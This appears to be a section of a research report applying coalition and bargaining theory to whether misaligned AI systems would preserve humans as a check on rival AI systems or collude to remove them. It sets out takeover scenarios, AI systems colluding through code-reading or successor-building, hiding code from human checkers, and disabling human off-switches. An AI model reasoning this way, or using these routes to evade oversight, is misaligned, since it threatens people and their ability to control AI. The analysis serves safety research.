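In 1956 the sociologist Caplow proposed a theory of which alliances form in a group of three, and he extended it in 1959. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, lists the theory's four assumptions. First, a stronger member can control a weaker one and tries to do so. Second, each member would rather control two others than one, and one than none. Third, allies add their strengths together. Fourth, if a strong member tries to force a weaker one into a bad alliance, the others form a better one against the strong member.

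Caplow's predictions depend on how the strengths compare:

| Strengths | Example | Predicted alliance |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1, 1, 1 | Any two |
| One stronger than each of two equals, but not than both together | 3, 2, 2 | The two weaker members |
| One weaker than two equals | 2, 2, 1 | The weakest with either of the others |
| All different, strongest below the other two combined | 4, 3, 2 | The weakest with either of the others |
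| Strongest equal to the other two combined | 3, 2, 1 | The strongest with either of the others |
| Strongest above the other two combined | 4, 2, 1 | None |

The 4-3-2 case is the one that matters for humans, since strengths of 100, 98 and 5 follow the same pattern. The middle member would much rather join the weakest than the strongest, because the strongest would control it, whereas with the weakest it would control its ally and, through the alliance, the strongest too. The strongest is happy with either partner, so the weakest is in every alliance that Caplow predicts. If the two stronger members grow tenfold, to 1,000 and 980, while the weakest stays at 5, the strongest exceeds the other two combined and Caplow predicts no alliance.

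The weakest member attracts allies because they can control it, so humans would be popular partners but would have less control than their ally. In Shenoy's mathematical version, the weakest member of a 4-3-2 group has a third of the control in an alliance with either of the others, and its ally has two-thirds. If all three join, the weakest has none. The theory therefore gives A a reason to choose humans as partners, but as subordinates.

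Psychologists soon tested such predictions on students. Vinacke and Arkoff published a study of groups of three in 1957, and *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition* (Vinacke, 1963) summarizes the experimental findings to that point. Players with unequal weights competed in a simple board game and could bargain over alliances. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players allied against the strongest significantly often.

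This is odd because any two of the three players could beat the third, so the player with 4 was in practice no more powerful than the player with 2. Vinacke concluded that players responded to how strong the others seemed, and that an alliance of the two weaker players also appealed to them because it seemed fair. Kelley and Arrowood showed in 1960 that this alliance was especially likely when players were also rewarded for their weight itself. For example, if players receive 4, 3 and 2 points for their weights and any alliance gets another 2 to share, an equal split between the two weaker players brings one level with the strongest and the other up to 3.

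The students also formed alliances when one player was stronger than the other two combined, though none should have formed. This happened in between a sixth and three-fifths of games, depending on the experiment. Later attempts to predict such choices had mixed success. In *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation*, Shelly (1968) found that a model based on chance failed in three of four conditions, and still failed in one after he adjusted it to match how often players formed no alliance.

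Vinacke's own experiment in 1963 made a more basic change by having groups compete against each other. He paired off 40 groups of three, with 60 men and 60 women in all. In 24 contests, the groups guessed the answers to long multiplications or played a game like matching pennies. Members voted on their group's entry, each with as many votes as their weight. A winning group split half the prize according to weight and voted on how to divide the rest.

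When the three had an outside opponent, most groups formed an alliance of all three in more than half of their contests. In the older board game, where the three competed only with each other, only two of 30 male groups ever formed such an alliance, and only four of 30 female groups did so in more than a quarter of their games. Alliances of two against one were common in that game but largely disappeared when there was an outside opponent.

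These experiments are mixed evidence for the claim that misaligned AI systems would keep humans as a check on each other. They show that people will often join a weaker party against a stronger one, even when they could do as well with the stronger. But the players were students competing for a few cents, and part of the effect seems to have come from a mistake about who was powerful and from a sense of fairness. A misaligned AI system that calculates correctly and doesn't care about fairness might not prefer weak allies. The effect of an outside opponent is also a worry. If A and B see each other as rivals, humans may be useful as an ally to one of them, but if both come to see humans as the opponent, the same tendency would unite the AI systems.

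### When humans do not act as one

All of these models treat humans as a single player. If humans split, they shift the balance only by the difference between the help they give A and the help they give B. In the example where A has a strength of 98, B has 100 and humans have 5, if humans with a strength of 3 join A and those with a strength of 2 join B, A gains a net 1, which is less than the gap of 2, so it still loses.

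B therefore doesn't have to win over most of humanity. If people with 30% of human strength switch to B, each side has a strength of 101.5, and B wins with one more defector. B could also persuade people to stay neutral, but people with 60% of human strength would have to do so to erase A's lead.

Park and Tegmark study why people who face a common threat fail to unite. The threat in their model is the movement of companies and supporters that wants AI to replace human work, and they don't model an AI system with its own goals. But the mathematics applies to any two sides. The human side has *m* parts, its opponent has *n* parts and *s* times the total strength, and they fight a series of battles along a line until one side has nothing left. Only one part of each side fights at a time, so a side with many parts brings little strength to each battle. If chances in a battle are proportional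 to strength, the human side wins the whole conflict with probability

q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ), where x = sm/n

provided that x is not 1. As an illustration, take a united opponent that is twice as strong as all humans together. United humans win a third of the time. If they split into two parts, their chance falls to 24%, and with four parts it falls to 12.5%. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is always best against a strong enough opponent. Against a weak one it may not be. If the opponent had only a tenth of human strength, four parts would do better than one (98% against 91%), because the opponent would have to beat them all in turn. Humans facing a powerful AI system are more likely to be in the first situation.

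Yet people may refuse to unite even when it would help them. In the model, unity has an immediate cost *c* for each member, and victory brings each a benefit *b* in every later period. Members discount the future at a rate *r*, and any of them can veto the alliance. A member agrees only if

(increase in q) × (b/c) / (eʳ − 1) ≥ 1

In the example above, going from four parts to one increases *q* by about 21 points. A member with a discount rate of 5% a year would accept a loss of up to four years' benefits, while one with a rate of 50% would accept a loss of only about a third of one year's.

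Besides impatience, Park and Tegmark identify four beliefs that keep people from uniting. Members may think they have little to lose, that they would gain from the other side's victory, that the other side will win whatever they do, or that it is too weak to worry about. Each belief would help B, which could spread different ones among different groups of people. Humans could try to divide the AI systems in return. Park and Tegmark see whistleblowers in AI companies as a way to divide the industry, and "Paying AI systems to inform on each other" covers the equivalent for AI systems.

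Division gives humans some insurance, because if some support A and others support B, some will be on the winning side, though the winner may not keep its allies (see "Whether humans would be kept once the rival is beaten"). But division also lets A choose which humans to recruit. A needs slightly more than two-fifths of human strength to overcome a gap of 2, and it has no use for the rest unless B might recruit them.

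## Whether humans would be kept once the rival is beaten

If humans help AI system A defeat a rival system B, A no longer needs an ally and has probably taken over B's hardware. Humans who foresee this should hesitate before they help A win. A has a similar reason to hesitate before joining B against humans, because B is stronger and would then have only A left to deal with. These fears can keep any two parties from eliminating the third, even when each would like to be rid of the other two.

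### Three parties who can't trust each other

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this situation for regimes such as juntas, where no institution makes members keep their promises. In the simplest version, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else. Expelled members lose everything and have no further say. The others share all resources in proportion to their power, so each member wants the group to be as small as possible, as long as they stay in it. The same rule then applies among those who remain.

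Everyone foresees the later expulsions, so members support an expulsion only if they will survive the ones that follow. Suppose humans have a strength of 3, A has 4 and B has 5. The total is 12, so nobody has a majority alone, but any two together do.

| Who takes over | Their strength | What happens next | Who therefore refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and A | 7 of 12 | A has 4 of the 7 and expels humans | Humans |
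| Humans and B | 8 of 12 | B has 5 of the 8 and expels humans | Humans |
| A and B | 9 of 12 | B has 5 of the 9 and expels A | A |

In every pair, at least one party would refuse to remove the third, so all three remain. Under this arrangement, A gets a third of all resources. It would get four-ninths if it helped B remove humans, but only until B turned on it. The coalition of three is self-enforcing because no smaller coalition that could replace it would last.

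B isn't beaten in this outcome, because humans refuse to help A defeat it, for the same reason that A refuses to help B get rid of humans. So in the model, when there are only two AI systems, humans are secure only as long as neither wins.

Whether A refuses also depends on how patient it is. If B would wait ten years before turning on A, A would have a larger share for those ten years, and it would gain from joining B if it valued each year less than about 87% as much as the year before. If B would wait only one year, A would gain only if it valued the next year less than a quarter as much as the present one.

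### Where the balance fails

Suppose humans have a strength of 1, AI system A has 4 and AI system B has 6. B has more than half the total strength, so it can expel both of the others at once. All three remain only if humans have more strength than the gap between A and B, which is also the condition for humans and A together to be stronger than B. If the strengths are 5, 98 and 100, the gap is 2 and humans are safe. If both AI systems then grow tenfold while humans stay at 5, the gap becomes 20 and humans are no longer safe.

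Exact equality between A and B is just as bad for humans. If humans have a strength of 2 and A and B have 4 each, A and B hold 8 of the 10 and can remove humans together. Each one's share then rises from 40% to 50%, and neither has the majority it would need to expel the other. If humans instead joined A to remove B first, A would hold 4 of the remaining 6 and would expel them.

The third failure can happen without any change in strength. In the 3-4-5 case, if B can bind itself not to attack A, A no longer has a reason to refuse to help remove the humans. Removing them raises A's share from 33% to 44% and B's from 42% to 56%. B benefits from being able to bind itself because A won't cooperate otherwise. "How AI systems might settle with each other and leave humans out" examines whether AI systems could bind themselves in this way.

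Humans therefore do best when the AI systems are close enough in strength for human help to matter, but still have reason to fear each other. The model assumes that the stronger side always wins and that fighting itself causes no losses. If war does cause losses and its outcome is uncertain, systems that are nearly equal may behave as if they were equal, so the case of equality could matter even if exact equality is unlikely.

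For example, suppose that a war destroys a fifth of all resources, that the peaceful division is proportional to strength, and that the battle formula from the previous section applies with R = 0.1. If B has a strength of 100 and humans don't help A, B gains from attacking only if A has less than about 94. Humans with a strength of 5 can deter B by helping A only when A has between about 89 and 94. Below that, B would attack even if humans helped A. At 98, A is safe without humans and can help B remove them, so the gap of 2 that looked ideal for humans is too small to protect them here.

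### More than two AI systems

A third AI system can take over the role that humans had. Suppose humans have a strength of 1 and three AI systems have strengths of 6, 8 and 10. As in the 3-4-5 case, any two AI systems that expelled the third would then turn on each other, so the three form a self-enforcing coalition without humans. Together they have 24 of the total strength of 25, so they can expel humans safely.

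But an additional rival can also save humans. If an AI system called C, with a strength of 10, joins humans, A and B, with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the original three have 12 of the total 22 and can expel C. They then return to the balance that holds all three together. Humans survive C's defeat because A and B remain and still fear each other.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that when members have nearly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. With strengths of 10, 11, 12 and 13, the three weakest members expel the strongest. Being weaker helps there, but only if a member is nearly as strong as the others. With strengths of 1, 6, 8 and 10, the three strongest members expel the weakest, and humans among superhuman AI systems are more likely to be in that member's position.

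### When human strength is falling

The coalition model assumes that everyone's strength stays fixed, but AI systems may quickly become more powerful. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why such a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

His starting point is that war destroys resources, so some peaceful division should be better for both sides. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40% from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both, leaving 20% to bargain over.

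Dividing resources works if both sides keep to the division. Suppose B is gone, and A and humans have resources worth 100 a year to share for eleven years. A war would destroy a fifth of what remains, and the winner would take the rest. Humans would have an even chance of winning this year, but only a 10% chance from next year on, because A is growing stronger.

If humans fight now, they can expect half of 880, or 440. If they wait, A only has to offer them 8 a year from next year, or 80 over ten years, since that is all they could expect from a war by then. Even if A also gave them everything this year, they would get only 180 in total, so they fight.

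A would much rather promise humans 45 a year, which would leave it with 55 instead of the 40 it can expect from war. Humans would also prefer this to war. But next year A could cut the payment to 8, and humans would have no good way to respond. This is the commitment problem, and here the side that expects to grow weaker attacks. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as arguable examples of such preventive wars.

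The claim that A would keep humans as a check on B could fail even before A has won. Humans who expect A to drop them after its victory have a reason to turn on it while they still can, or to help B for longer than A would like. A knows this, so it has a reason to disarm them while B is still a threat. If A did defeat B, it might gain B's data centres and grow much stronger almost at once, so humans would do better to help A avoid defeat without helping it win.

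### Goldstein on war between AI and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems of roughly human power whose goals conflict with ours. He thinks shifts in power are especially likely with AI because its abilities tend to grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AI systems may learn to improve themselves. He therefore proposes a cap on increases in AI capabilities. To preserve the three-way balance, the cap would have to apply to both A and B. If only A obeyed it, B could become so much stronger than A that human help no longer mattered.

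Goldstein also expects AI systems and humans to disagree about who would win a war, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides might interpret the same information differently. War becomes more likely when each side overestimates its chances.

The same kind of mistake between A and B could be fatal for humans. In the 3-4-5 case, A protects humans because it knows it would lose to B. But suppose A and B can remove humans without losing anything, and then fight a war that destroys a fifth of everything. A gains on average if its chance of winning is above 42%, and B gains if its chance is above 52%. If each thinks its own chance is 60%, they will remove humans together, and each will expect to win the war. They could also choose this if they agreed that A's chance was between 42% and 48%, because the winner would also get the quarter that humans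 hold now.

Uncertainty about strength can increase human leverage, as the previous section showed, but it also gives A some hope of beating B without humans, which weakens A's reason to protect them.

The third cause of war Goldstein discusses is a lack of focal points, obvious similarities that help enemies agree on limits. Two countries can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have little to offer in return for such restraint. One remedy he proposes is giving AI systems physical territory.

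A and B would probably find it easier to agree on limits with each other. Both depend on data centres, and both might want to protect stored copies of themselves. They could agree to spare these and still attack human cities without restraint. Humans might therefore be the main victims of a war between AI systems that did fairly little damage to the systems themselves.

Goldstein's account of how AI systems might form a government also counts against the claim that misaligned AI systems would keep humans as a check. The systems could start with joint strikes against companies that employ AI workers, and later pay for shared research. Eventually they might raise money for police forces that protected ordinary AI systems from both humans and rogue AI systems. If such a force could protect one AI system from another, the first would no longer need humans for this. Goldstein doesn't predict that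 AI systems will form a government, and he argues that they could fight humans without one. He means his analysis to apply to a single powerful agent as well as to a union or government of different AI systems, so it is more informative about a war between AI systems and humans than about how rivalry among AI systems might prevent one.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein also start from a conflict between two players, humans and AI. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, since a limited attack would invite retaliation. Only the order of the figures below matters.

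| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to switch them off.

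Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting their owners make them work. In one version, an AI system that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500, so the system prefers obeying to a war that would give it 1,000. But this result is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 to humans, there would be only 3,999 to divide when AI systems obeyed. AI systems would obey only if they got more than 1,000, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving AI systems alone only if they got more than 3,000, so no division could satisfy both. AI systems would also doubt that humans would respect a right that made humans worse off.

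Their remedy is to give AI systems the legal rights described earlier, above all the right to make contracts. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as payment for an hour of computing time or a vaccine formula, though they can't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity. Small bargains also create wealth, because each side values what it gets more than what it gives up. In the model, a completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the sides can repeat it indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have brought.

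This gives humans a reason to expect peace, but the number makes that reason look stronger than it is. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, as if attacking wiped out everything it had already earned from trade. A real AI system might keep most of those earnings. It could trade for as long as humans were useful and attack once they were not. So only the value of *future* trade protects humans at any moment, however much trade there has already been.

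Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. This isn't true if the discount is large enough. If A values each exchange 0.1% less than the previous one, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 to it, and A would rather attack. The discount has to be below 0.06% per exchange for trade to be worth more than 5,000. An AI system that can wait for centuries might meet this condition, but one that expects its developer to replace it next year would not.

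Even when trade is valuable enough that each side prefers peace if it expects peace, mistrust can still cause conflict, because each side prefers to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that granting AIs rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade a mixture of Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could remove the other easily and replace its workers with machines.

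An AI system can still gain from trading with humans after B is beaten, when it no longer needs them as a check on B. Salib and Goldstein's model can't show how these two reasons for keeping humans would interact, because it treats all AI systems as one player. They think that assumption may be realistic at first, since copies of the first human-level system could share a goal, and its arrival might discourage investment in other systems.

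### Where Salib and Goldstein expect this to fail

Salib and Goldstein distinguish three levels of AI power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, so there is little danger for rights to reduce. Moderate-power systems have a chance of escaping or defeating humans but could suffer heavy losses, and rights can keep the peace with them. High-power systems could defeat humans with almost no losses and no longer need them. Salib and Goldstein write that humans are "dead either way" if the first systems to get rights are this powerful.

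They argue that AI systems would have to be extremely powerful to reach the top level. The systems would need weapons that left everything valuable intact and killed people too quickly for them to destroy any of it in revenge. They would also have to do without human labour, which might still be worth buying even if the systems were better than humans at every job.

Whether an AI system would keep humans after beating its rival depends on what it is short of. If it is short of chips, it might pay humans to maintain its servers and save its computing power for harder problems, since humans don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, humans would compete with it for something they need to survive, and it would do better to take over the power stations. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would no longer protect humans in this case. They also note that humans could sell their resources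 only once, so if their labour had no value, trade would stop protecting them once those resources were sold.

If there are two AI systems, A and B, A might be strong enough to kill all humans easily but still unable to do so safely, because B would attack while A was busy. Humans could then survive for a while alongside a system that would have high power if it were alone. When B loses, A may immediately reach the level of power at which neither the losses from war nor the gains from trade protect humans.

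Rights could even make the outcome worse. A moderate-power system might stay at peace while it used its earnings to buy computing power and weapons, then go to war once it reached high power and humans had no chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, with penalties based on how much a violation adds to their power. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely. These rules are sensible while humans can enforce them, but they would be hardest to enforce against the most powerful systems, where they matter most.

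### What could make the arrangement last longer

Slower growth in AI power can prevent the war, even though the human share still shrinks. In the eleven-year example, humans fought because their chance of winning fell from 50% to 10% in a single year. Suppose it instead fell by four points a year and reached 10% only in the last year. A could then keep the peace by giving humans 72 of the 100 in the first year and somewhat less each year after that, ending at 8. Humans would never do better by fighting than by accepting these payments.

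Slow growth would also give humans time to strengthen their own position. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans don't have to stop AI systems from growing if they can increase, at the same rate, what those systems would lose by attacking. They mention better defensive technology and new skills that complement what AI systems do. With several AI systems, slow growth would help only if the rivals stayed closely matched, since B could overtake A gradually as well as suddenly.

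Small exchanges could prolong the arrangement if they kept both A and B dependent on human work that neither could quickly replace. They would help much less if humans handed over something permanent each time, such as a chip factory, because A would need humans less after every exchange.

The ability to destroy assets that AI systems need may protect humans for longer than their labour can. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems tried to take over. Losing that production would hurt AI systems more than humans, because most human computing runs on ordinary chips. They also note that an off switch for AI would not have to be perfectly reliable to make an attack too risky.

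Suppose A has a 90% chance of defeating humans and a war destroys a fifth of all resources. A expects to get 72% of the original resources by attacking, so it would rather fight than let humans keep more than 28%. If defeated humans could destroy half of whatever was left, A would expect only 36%, and humans could bargain for as much as 64%. This would work even after B was gone, as long as A couldn't disable the system first and still needed new chips.

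While B still exists, such a threat could also make A protect humans from B, because if B attacked and humans destroyed the chip factories, A would lose its supply too. But both AI systems would be safer without the threat, so they would have a reason to disable it together before either turns on the other.

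## How AI systems might settle with each other and leave humans out

In the earlier examples, humans survived because A couldn't trust B. If B could convince A that it wouldn't attack once humans were gone, the two systems would do better to remove humans together. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects sufficiently intelligent systems to manage this. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he thinks twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humans, because humans can't reason reliably about the systems' code and so can't take part in their agreements. He also expects schemes for playing AI systems off against each other to stop working once the systems can reason about each other's code, even if they can only estimate what that code is.

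In Yudkowsky's example, one AI system designs tiny machines and another checks the designs for danger. Secretly, the designer wants staples and the checker wants paper clips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, without knowing what the checker wants. This works only if the checker can verify the commitment, which he thinks a human-level mind couldn't do. The designer could also hide code in its design that a superhuman checker would notice but humans would not. That code would be for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two systems.

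Yudkowsky made the same argument in his Twitter exchange with D'Angelo, who had asked why a balance of power among AI systems would not keep the law in force. Yudkowsky answered that there would be a balance of power, but humans would have no part in it. Superintelligences, he said, could make "logical handshakes", agreements that rest on each side's reasoning about the other, or build new systems that they all trusted.

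D'Angelo replied that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky said lawyers can't casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that many wouldn't, but said the problem of building even one AI system that wouldn't want to is unsolved.

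The example of the lawyers shows that frequent contact doesn't always produce a conspiracy, but lawyers have consciences and have to live among the people they would betray. Yudkowsky's answer explains why misaligned systems might be willing to get rid of humans, but not why they would trust each other while doing it.

### Whether rivals have anything to agree on

A and B can only make a deal if some outcome is better for both than a fight. In an online discussion of AI collusion, one commenter doubted that such an outcome would exist. He argued that systems with long-term goals all compete for the same universe, so whatever one gains the other loses, and A has no more reason to join B against humans than to join humans against B.

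Another commenter pointed out that this isn't quite a zero-sum contest. Suppose humans can switch off both systems, and each system values controlling everything at 100 and being switched off at 0. If they remove humans and toss a coin for control, each can expect a value of 50. The coin toss would be worthless to A only if A valued B's victory at −100. But A wants mathematical proofs and B wants a large trading balance, so A is indifferent to what B wants. Yudkowsky accepts that systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he doubts that anyone could build such a pair with present methods.

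The second commenter is right about the structure of the game, but A could make the same deal with humans, removing B and tossing a coin with them instead. The mutual gain from a deal therefore doesn't explain why A would choose B over humans. That choice makes sense only if A and B are better at making or keeping agreements with each other than either is with humans.

### Reading each other's code

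Suppose two AI systems, A and B, could take over together if both kept quiet about the plan. Each could instead report the other to humans. The figures below are invented and use a scale where 100 means control of everything.

| | B keeps quiet | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 50 each | A 0, B 60 |
| A informs | A 60, B 0 | 10 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each system does better by informing, so both inform and get 10 each.

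This is a prisoner's dilemma only if humans reward a lone informant with more than half of everything. If the reward were only 30, A would prefer to keep quiet as long as it thought B was more than one-third likely to keep quiet too. "Paying AI systems to inform on each other" covers what humans could realistically offer.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how agents could escape such a dilemma through program equilibrium. Each agent's program reads the other's before it acts, and the pair is in equilibrium if neither agent could do better by changing only its own program. For example, A and B might both choose this program:

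*If the other program is identical to this one, keep quiet. Otherwise, inform.*

Both programs then keep quiet, and each system gets 50. If A switched to any other program, B's program would inform on A, and A would get at most 10. Neither system has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and nobody enforces the deal.

A single extra space in one program would break this deal, and systems from different companies are unlikely to have identical programs. Mihaly Barasz, Yudkowsky and several colleagues addressed this problem in 2014 with programs that look for proofs. Their simplest program cooperates, which in this game means keeping quiet, if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise refuses.

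Two such programs both keep quiet, rather than each waiting for the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can also prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs keep quiet". If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and keep quiet, which would make the statement true. This can be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both keep quiet, and each program finds it. The programs can be written differently, and neither can be tricked into keeping quiet alone as long as the logic is sound.

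This result shows how AI systems could leave humans out without being hostile to them. Such a program could prove nothing about humans' code, because they have none, so it would refuse to cooperate with them. Barasz and his colleagues also designed a program that cooperates with the simple one but takes advantage of anyone who cooperates unconditionally, as humans would if they just trusted A.

But A and B are probably neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. MIRI's list also includes Yudkowsky's complaint that people have no idea what goes on inside these "giant inscrutable matrices". A much more intelligent system might understand them better, but people's failure to do so is a reason to doubt that systems of roughly human ability could prove much about each other.

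They might not need proof. Yudkowsky suggested in the same online discussion that a system could simulate many possible versions of its partner and cooperate if enough of them would cooperate in return. Suppose A and B each keep quiet only if they judge that the other will, and each judges correctly with probability *q*. A can expect 50*q* if it keeps quiet and 60(1 − *q*) + 10*q* if it informs, so keeping quiet is better if *q* is above 60%. If A counted being deleted as a loss of 100, the threshold would rise to 80%, which still wouldn't require A and B to understand each other anywhere near perfectly.

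A worse problem is that B could show A one program and run another. A could inspect B's hardware, or rely on chips that certify which program they are running, but it would then have to trust whoever made the chips and holds their secret keys, and at first those people are humans. B might also rewrite itself later. In the case where humans, A and B have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, A needs to know what B will do after humans are gone. Even an accurate reading of B's present code isn't enough to predict that if B can change the code.

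Better tools for reading AI systems could also help humans. The 60% threshold doesn't depend on who does the reading, so if humans could tell in time whether A meant to keep a deal, and punish it if it didn't, A would have a reason to keep the deal. Humans could even use proofs that only a superintelligence could find, because a short and simple program can check a long proof. But they would have to understand what the proof was about. A proof that a program never sends instructions to a certain factory could be useful, but nobody knows how to write "this system will treat humans well" as a mathematical statement.

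### Building a successor together

Instead of trusting each other, A and B could build a new system to act for both of them and hand over everything they own. The successor might try to maximise a weighted sum:

*w* × (how well A's goal is met) + (1 − *w*) × (how well B's goal is met)

In the example at the start of the report, a war without the government would give A 24% of all resources and B 56%, and destroy the other 20%. Both would therefore do better than they would by fighting if they agreed to any division that gives A between 24% and 44% and B the rest. If they split the 20% equally, A would get 34% and B would get 66%.

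Whether setting *w* to 0.34 gives A 34% of the resources depends on how the formula measures each goal, so A has to check much more than the weight. If every extra unit of resources is worth the same to each system, the successor gives everything to B, because a unit counts for 0.66 in B's hands and only 0.34 in A's. If the formula instead uses the logarithm of each side's resources, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before, A gets exactly 34%.

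Ruthenis has argued that superintelligent systems could settle with each other and leave humans out. If humans can in principle solve the problem of giving an AI system the goals they intend, he expects superintelligences to solve it for themselves and describe their own goals precisely. Humans couldn't join the agreement because, in this scenario, they haven't solved the problem and can't tell whether a proposed successor has their goals. One of the AI systems could give them the solution, but it has no reason to give another party a share, and it could give them a false solution they couldn't detect.

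AI systems far beyond human ability could plausibly settle with each other by jointly building a successor that serves both sets of goals. For systems nearer the human level, this idea conflicts with Salib's argument that they might be afraid to build even their own successors. A system that can't pass on its own goals would find it even harder to build one that faithfully serves two sets of goals while its rival helps write the code.

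A's rival could also sabotage the successor during construction, for example by corrupting the training data so that the successor secretly favours B. Ruthenis admits this danger, but replies that humans sometimes cooperate on treaties and that cryptography might let the systems approve a successor only if it has the promised goals. A also doesn't need to be certain that the successor hasn't been sabotaged. If the successor would give A 60% when built as agreed and nothing when sabotaged, A should prefer it to an alliance with the government as long as the chance of sabotage is below 16%.

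The timing is harder to fix. While the government is willing to help A, A can expect 50.4% from that alliance, so it should accept no less from a successor. Once the government is gone, B can expect 56% from war and won't leave A more than 44%, so B would no longer honor any division that was acceptable to A beforehand. A should therefore refuse to help remove humans until the successor is in control or something else binds B. Ruthenis expects the systems to remove humans first and build the successor later, because they couldn't build it under human supervision. In this example, that order works only if B already has some other way to commit itself.

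If several AI systems built a successor together, it might protect humans if one of its makers cared about them. The protection would then come from that maker's partial alignment, not from rivalry among the makers. A commenter in the discussion of collusion imagined one system that wanted to keep humans but remove their pleasure, and another that wanted to keep them and increase it. The obvious compromise is to keep humans and leave their pleasure alone. Another participant still expected twenty such systems to kill everyone and divide the universe, though he thought he might value a little of what they made with it.

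### Reasoning alike

A and B might cooperate without exchanging any messages or reading any code. If A believes that B reasons exactly as it does, A can expect that B will probably make the same choice. Both get 10 if they both inform and 50 if they both keep quiet, so A keeps quiet.

Ruthenis expects superintelligent systems to become similar in this way because there is only one reality to be right about. Reasoners differ in their mistakes, and better reasoners make fewer of them, so their thinking converges. A system that planned to cheat would know that the plan wouldn't work because the others had thought of it too. Humans would be left out because they don't reason like the systems and can't predict them. He compares this to suspects who have had no chance to agree on an alibi. Two who know each other well may still invent the same story, but a stranger's story wouldn't match and would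 be recognized as a lie.

The systems don't have to be identical. If A thinks B will make the same choice with probability *q*, its expected results are the same as when the systems read each other's code, so 60% is again enough. But A's choice has no influence on B here, whereas in the code-reading case B reacted to what it learned about A. On the standard view in game theory, A should inform, because that gives it a better result whatever B has decided. A will keep quiet only if it follows a logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who runs the same reasoning. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is rational, so not every superintelligence would necessarily adopt it.

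Even if AI systems agree about the facts, they may not agree on a deal. A and B may both know that any share between 24% and 44% for A would be better than war, but A would prefer a principle that gives it 44%, and B one that gives it 24%. They also have to choose when to act. Two suspects can give the same alibi because they have a usual café to name. Rival AI systems with different histories might have nothing equally obvious to settle on, unless equal division or some similar principle seems natural to both.

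The argument is most convincing for copies of one model, which share a history and reason in nearly the same way. If each copy wants power for itself, the copies are real rivals, but their similar reasoning may be how they would cooperate. Rivalry among copies is therefore a poor basis for claiming that misaligned AI systems would keep humans as a check on other AI systems.

### Talking faster than humans can

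Ruthenis considers all these mechanisms plausible but thinks the case against humans doesn't need them. He argues that powerful parties who hate each other often cooperate against weaker ones because they can communicate with each other far more easily than with the weak. His examples are oligarchs, executives and colonial powers (see "Weaker parties between stronger rivals in history and nature").

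In his argument, humans offer A an alliance against B, and A sincerely considers it. Before A next meets the humans, it negotiates with B many times on other subjects. In one of these negotiations, A gains a small advantage by hinting that humans don't like B. B grows suspicious and starts to prepare. This makes the secret alliance worth less to A, so A is more willing to use it as a bargaining chip again. Eventually B learns of the offer and makes a better one. Humans can't improve theirs because they don't know what B has offered, or even that it has made an offer.

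In the opening example, A had a 70% chance of winning with the government's help and could expect 50.4% of all resources. Suppose B finds out and prepares, which cuts A's chance to 55%. After giving the government the same tenth of its winnings, A can now expect only 39.6% from the alliance. B offers A 42%, and A accepts. B has no reason to break its promise, because the 58% it keeps is more than the 56% it would get by attacking A once the government was gone. The two systems have excluded humans without reading each other's code, building a successor or reasoning alike.

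If the secret doesn't get out, fast communication achieves less. A wants more than 50.4%, and B would have a reason to break a promise of that much as soon as humans were gone. Talking faster helps A and B find a bargain but could help only a little in making them keep it. They could divide a large deal into thousands of small steps and stop as soon as one side cheated. But this works only while a cheater still has later steps to lose, and A would be most vulnerable just after the step that removed humans.

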